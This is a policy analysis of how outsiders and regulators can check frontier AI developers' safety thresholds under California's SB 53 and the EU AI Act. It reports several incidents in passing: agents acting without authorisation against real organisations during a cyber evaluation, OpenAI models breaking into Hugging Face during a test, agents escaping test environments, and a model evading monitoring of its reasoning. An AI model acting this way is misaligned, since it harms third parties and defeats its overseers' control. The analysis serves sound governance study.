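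AISI's access is still limited. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI also had too little time to finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, and up to 80% of the records of long simulated cyberattacks lacked summaries of the model's reasoning. AISI reported that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall.

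AISI is just as careful when it reports dangerous abilities. It described Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems, which allows for the possibility that further tests might find greater abilities.

AISI did not say whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold set by Anthropic or anyone else, and it does not rule on a company's threshold in any of its published evaluations discussed here. In the findings quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute also cautions that its evidence doesn't show "when AI will reach specific capability thresholds". Not ruling on companies' thresholds fits its job of informing governments about AI rather than enforcing companies' promises. It may also be prudent, since companies often submit to outside testing voluntarily and might cooperate less with an institute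 that ruled against them.

AISI's results could still show that a threshold was crossed if the developer had defined that threshold in terms of AISI's tests. If Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, AISI's published result would have shown a crossing without further judgment. Anthropic's actual wording refers to complete autonomy and novel offensive capabilities, so the same result is only evidence of a crossing.

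Realistic testing can be dangerous. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A week later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models had exceeded the intended limits of a test. Evaluators need permissive conditions to find out what a model can do, but such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to be more careful about allowing them.

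### Which outsiders could show a crossing

The table compares four kinds of outsider. "Special access" means time using the relevant version of the model with its safeguards off. "Plausible" means the outsider could make a serious case, but the developer could still reasonably reject it.

| Outsider | Numeric threshold | Qualitative threshold | Mixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of public documents | Shown if the developer publishes a score past the number; otherwise neither | Plausible: the reader can compare published results with the wording, but the developer decides what the words mean | Plausible: a published score can show that the developer had to investigate, but not what it should have concluded |
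| Researcher with ordinary paid access | Shown if the test is public and the model passes despite its safeguards; a low score shows neither | Plausible: safeguards may hide the ability, and words such as "meaningful" remain open | Plausible: the researcher may reproduce a high score but lacks the rest of the evidence |
| Evaluator with special access | Shown if the evaluator can run the specified test and publish the result | Shown if the wording names an observable ability; otherwise plausible | Plausible: the evaluator can check the score and criticise the reasoning, but the developer's experts may still disagree |
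| Regulator who can demand records | Shown if the developer ran the test and kept the results | Plausible; shown if records reveal that staff had a working definition and the model met it | Plausible: records reveal how staff weighed the evidence, but a different judgment is not proof |

A researcher with ordinary access could more easily show that a model had crossed a qualitative threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, than the table suggests. If the public model produced working exploits for many hardened systems, its safeguards would not weaken that evidence, though they exist to prevent such output.

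An outside evaluator can sometimes show that a model crossed a threshold without deep access to it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: asking the model questions, limited access to its internal workings, and full access, which includes retraining it. They link these levels to the EU Code, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Asking questions may be enough to show that a model can do something, if its safeguards are off. Deeper access matters more for confirming that a model is below a threshold, because retraining may reveal abilities that questioning does not.

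Outsiders also get special access only if they are invited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of its Risk Reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web. Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, but MCNAIR found no sign that the company had asked outsiders to check its verdict on chemical and biological weapons.

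A regulator has an advantage if it can check internal records for how the company itself interpreted a vague threshold. If a memo defined "meaningful" help as a doubling of success rates, and a later trial found a tripling, the company could hardly claim that the word was too vague to apply. But if nobody ran the relevant tests, a regulator may also need the power to order them or run them itself.

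The EU's AI Office comes closest to being able to show that a threshold was crossed, because it receives detailed reports under the Code. California routinely receives much less, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims.

### Outsiders who disagreed with a verdict

Outsiders have disputed developers' verdicts, but as of December 2026 no outsider is known to have proved that a model had crossed a threshold its developer said it had not. No such case appears in the evaluations by AISI, METR, Irregular and SecureBio discussed here, in independent reviews of system cards, or in press coverage of the main disputes.

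The clearest challenge concerned GPT-5.6. OpenAI had placed its models below Critical because they could find flaws and parts of exploits but, in testing, could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", had done it during an internal test, with their tendency to refuse hacking tasks reduced.

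Several safety experts argued that the models appeared to have reached Critical, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). They had a serious case, because breaking into a real company is better evidence of capability than completing an exercise. The models' reduced refusals don't weaken that case, since the threshold concerns what a model can do. But the experts would also have had to show that Hugging Face's systems were "hardened" and that the strategy was "novel". The break-in also involved at least two models, so it didn't establish what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone.

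OpenAI determined soon after the incident that Astra might reach Critical, and confirmed this in September. If the pre-release model was an early version of Astra, the experts may have been right about it weeks before OpenAI announced its conclusion. But they could not have proved it, and they would have had no basis for the claim if Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept the break-in secret.

Other disputes fall further short of showing that a threshold was crossed. Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research depends on an estimated speedup that may or may not amount to a doubling of progress. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned missing safeguards, since OpenAI had already treated that model as High, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law GPT-5.3-Codex AI model watchdog claims* (2026). The US government temporarily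 restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after a jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, so that case also concerned safeguards rather than a capability verdict.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows that an evaluator with private material can find errors that a reader of the public report could not. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees and had asked five of them to clarify their answers. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of those five never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore 15 negative answers and one missing answer, not 16 negative answers.

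METR also criticised the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the answer of someone who saw a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher would have counted as evidence against a crossing. The survey's wording referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR (2026) wrote that, on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

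Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it or remove any text. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

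## Complaints, penalties and the incentive to be vague

Outsiders can accuse a developer of breaking a promise even if they can't show that its model crossed a threshold. In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and neither complaint required it to test a model.

### What California can punish

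SB 53 lets the state penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million as they narrowed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

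A developer may legally build a model that crosses every threshold in its framework. The developer breaks the law only if it then fails to do what the framework requires or misstates the result. To prove a breach, the state would therefore have to show that the model crossed the threshold, that the framework required the developer to act in response, and that the developer did not.

OpenAI's compliance framework makes the duty hard to identify because it doesn't list safeguards for each tier. OpenAI instead tailors safeguards to the model "as appropriate". It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides for itself what is acceptable. Proving that a model belonged in the highest cyber tier would therefore not be enough to show that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

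The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, and it is easier to use when the threshold is vague. A developer that reports that its model gives novices no "meaningful" help can usually find experts who reasonably thought so. But if its threshold is 60 on a named test and the model scored 63, it would struggle to defend a claim that the model was below the threshold. The exception covers only statements, so good faith does not excuse a developer that breaks its framework.

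SB 53 gives outsiders few ways to alert the state. It protects employees who assess or manage the relevant risks when they report violations to the attorney general, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model could therefore reach a company's highest tier without causing an incident that anyone has to report.

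### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required such models to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

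OpenAI answered that the Midas Project had misread the clause, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company also said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

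Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, written by Gallagher, adds that OpenAI's safety report was inconsistent. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on a later page it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

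The Midas Project based its complaint on OpenAI's own classification, so it didn't need to measure the model's hacking ability. In its defence, OpenAI read a second, undefined threshold into the clause by arguing that the safeguards also depended on long-range autonomy. This made a breach much harder to show, because someone then had to decide whether the model had that capability. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to do so and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair reason for doubt, but without a stated level of autonomy, neither side could prove its case.

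A court might have sided with the Midas Project anyway. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could treat a framework the same way, although it isn't a contract. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, returned to the dispute. He told Fortune that the models "clearly" had long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were. The reported days of independent work undermine OpenAI's excuse for the July models, but they don't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

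### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint was simpler. OpenAI's compliance framework, published in May 2026, had tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. By September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It had not published a tier in any category for any of these models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged at least three violations and stressed the missing assessments of loss of control, a danger OpenAI itself had been warning about.

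OpenAI repeated that it was confident of its compliance and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. This reply is partly convincing for cyber offence, because OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, whose definition closely matches Tier 3, so a reader can work out the missing tier. It is not convincing for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

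The compliance framework gives OpenAI a better defence than the one it offered. The company promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes the tiers for loss of control, apart from self-improvement, as exploratory. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, which may not include the tier itself. But OpenAI also commits, without the "where appropriate and practicable" qualification, to reviewing the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk. It is hard to see how it could have done this for loss of control without assigning a tier, and if it did assign one, the remaining question is whether it had to publish it. SB 53 separately requires a summary of each risk assessment and its results, which makes publishing nothing about an assessment hard to justify.

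The attorney general could settle much of this from internal records, without testing anything, by checking whether OpenAI had assessed loss of control for each model. No official response to the complaint is known.

The missing tier matters because outsiders could have checked it against OpenAI's own test results. Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to evade monitoring of written reasoning, which Astra usually managed in those tests when told to. Critics could have used that result to dispute a Tier 1 verdict, but because no verdict was published, they could complain only that it was missing.

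The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each release, and $9 million if it counted one for each release in each of the three categories with written tiers.

### Two lawsuits that don't depend on a threshold

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies.

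The state therefore doesn't have to prove that a model had reached the Critical threshold. It can rely on what OpenAI knew, what it promised and what its agents did. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a misleading promise can be enough without a breach.

The case also shows how little a regulator may get when it demands records. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. But Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This is one side's account, and OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some material. Still, if the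 state has to sue for a full list of incidents, it could have as much trouble getting the memo in which staff defined "substantial" uplift.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A count based on how many people OpenAI misled could be far higher. The court orders could change how OpenAI tests its models, so they may matter more to the company than the penalties under either count.

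Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier, asking a court to restrain the companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging. The nonprofits base their opening argument on incidents and on the companies' warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They don't begin with a measurement of any model either.

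### Fines and investigations in the EU

The European Commission has had stronger tools since August 2, 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by formally alerting the Commission to a dangerous model.

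The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's main rules, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access. A company that answered a formal request from the Commission with a few redacted messages would risk a fine for that alone.

These powers cover nearly everything an outsider needs to show that a model crossed a threshold, but they don't settle what the threshold means. The Code is voluntary, so a fine would have to rest on the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a model passed a tier without the promised safeguards, the Commission could treat that as evidence that its developer had neglected those duties. It could also find that a tier wasn't measurable, which California can't do under SB 53.

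The Commission's first cases may not test any of this. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought a research exemption excluded such testing from the law.

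The reported grounds for the investigations concern containment and testing, not whether a model passed a risk tier. Investigators could still examine the tiers, because a company's assessment of a model's hacking ability affects how securely it should have tested that model. But as with California's lawsuit, officials could establish that containment failed without deciding what any threshold meant.

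### Does the law reward vague wording?

When the state judges a developer against its own framework, a precise threshold seems to create more liability than a vague one. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that solves at least 60 of the 100 exercises in NetTest, the invented set of simulated break-ins, and then releases one that solved 63. The attorney general can prove the violation with the framework and the score. If the company had instead promised to withhold any model that gives "meaningful help", the attorney general would need to show that the company's experts could not reasonably have concluded that the model didn't.

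California's penalty is too small to explain much of the vagueness by itself. If a company had a 90% chance of the maximum $1 million penalty with a numeric threshold and a 10% chance with a qualitative one, vague wording would save it an expected $800,000. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion. At that rate, it would earn $800,000 in about 21 minutes. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with that turnover would be $600 million, so the same difference in probability would save it an expected $480 million. But the EU Code also calls for measurable tiers, so a signatory that used vague wording to avoid one fine might incur another.

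Avoiding a delayed release is probably a stronger motive to be vague, and it existed before either law. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" that its binding commitments created. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account suggests that a firm threshold may simply shift the pressure from how the threshold is worded to whether the developer concludes that a model has reached it.

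A precise threshold can also protect a company. A developer whose model scored 55 against a limit of 60 can settle a dispute by publishing the result, while one that promised no "meaningful" uplift may have to defend its judgment for years. OpenAI faced a public accusation even though its clause on misalignment safeguards was loosely worded. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer numeric limits where the company is sure to stay under them and vague wording where it might not.

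If legal liability makes companies vaguer, their compliance wording should be less specific than what they wrote before or elsewhere. The evidence is mixed.

| Commitment | Earlier or voluntary wording | Compliance wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | "Meaningful" help for novices, against the tools of 2021 | Almost identical | Hardly any |
| OpenAI, cyber, middle tier | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations | Adds "substantial" uplift to "small organizations" | More conditions to prove |
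| OpenAI, response to the highest cyber level | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while remaining risk is unacceptable | Less specific |
| OpenAI, safeguards against misalignment | Required at High for cyber; OpenAI disputes the conditions | "Appropriate" safeguards | Less specific |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | A doubling of the rate of progress | Number found only in the voluntary policy | Less specific |
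| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | Two tiers | More specific |
| xAI, restricted answers and dishonesty | Two numeric limits | Kept in December 2025, removed in June 2026 | Unchanged, then less specific |

OpenAI changed its thresholds less than it changed what it commits to do when a model reaches them. The Midas Project based its February complaint on a clause that tied particular safeguards to a particular level. Three months later, OpenAI published a compliance framework with no equivalent clause. A company that repeated OpenAI's February conduct under the new framework would not violate any such clause, though a critic could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together" describe its practices. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to the compliance framework.

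After finding that Astra might reach Critical, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Someone could ask whether pausing some work fulfills the promise to halt further development. Because that promise is in the voluntary document, the answer may have no consequences under SB 53.

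There are innocent explanations for the vague wording. OpenAI wrote one text to satisfy both California and the EU, and general wording is easier to use across legal systems. Its lawyers may also have been drafting the text long before February. Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document thin compared with its detailed voluntary one, and objects that the risk tiers carry no binding safeguards. But Anthropic also put its only cyber tiers in the legal document, along with manipulation tiers that contain percentages. A company set on minimizing its liability would be unlikely to add those tiers unless the EU Code left it little choice.

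xAI's history fits the incentive argument in outline but not in timing. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK, against a limit of 50%, which made xAI's breach of its August 2025 framework unusually easy to show. xAI nevertheless kept the limit in the version that became enforceable in January 2026. It removed the number only when it rewrote the document in the terms of the EU Code, perhaps because of the legal risk, or perhaps because the limit had never been a good measure of danger.

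The wording on when a company has to test can also be vague. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first pointed to those of the older model, then said that additional ones had confirmed the update was safe. A gain of 53 percentage points looks material in the ordinary sense, but Google could say that one reasoning score is little evidence of dangerous capabilities. Its promise gives no number for deciding when an update requires new evaluations.

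These comparisons show that SB 53 doesn't penalize vagueness, because a developer that writes less into its framework has less to comply with. They don't prove why any company chose its wording.

### What the remedies would change

California could ask for more detailed frameworks without amending SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, lists this among the state's early choices and also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. More detail would help outsiders if it covered the tests, the baseline and the rule for reaching a verdict, but more detail about committees and review meetings would only give them more procedures to check.

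According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could check a numeric threshold. For a qualitative one, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its procedure, but the text would not authorize the auditor to replace the company's judgment. Gallagher similarly argues that an audit would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

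The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that the blueprint's audits rely on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Illinois will need all three for its audits by 2028.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CSIS groups it with the California and Illinois laws as part of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. The act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Faster reports would tell the state sooner what a model had done, but they would make a threshold easier to check only if the incident showed the ability that the threshold describes.

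In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to impose stronger cybersecurity rules throughout model development and to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though the rules might also be necessary. The proposed rules would address the failures behind the Hugging Face attack but would not change each company's thresholds. Monitoring records could still help a regulator, since a log of a model breaking into a well-defended system is better evidence of its capabilities than most test scores.

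Developers still write the thresholds under all of these measures. Gallagher proposes changing that by following the model of American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards, and Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details. An expert body could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute, and outsiders could then compare two companies' models against the same threshold. In March 2026, however, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place.
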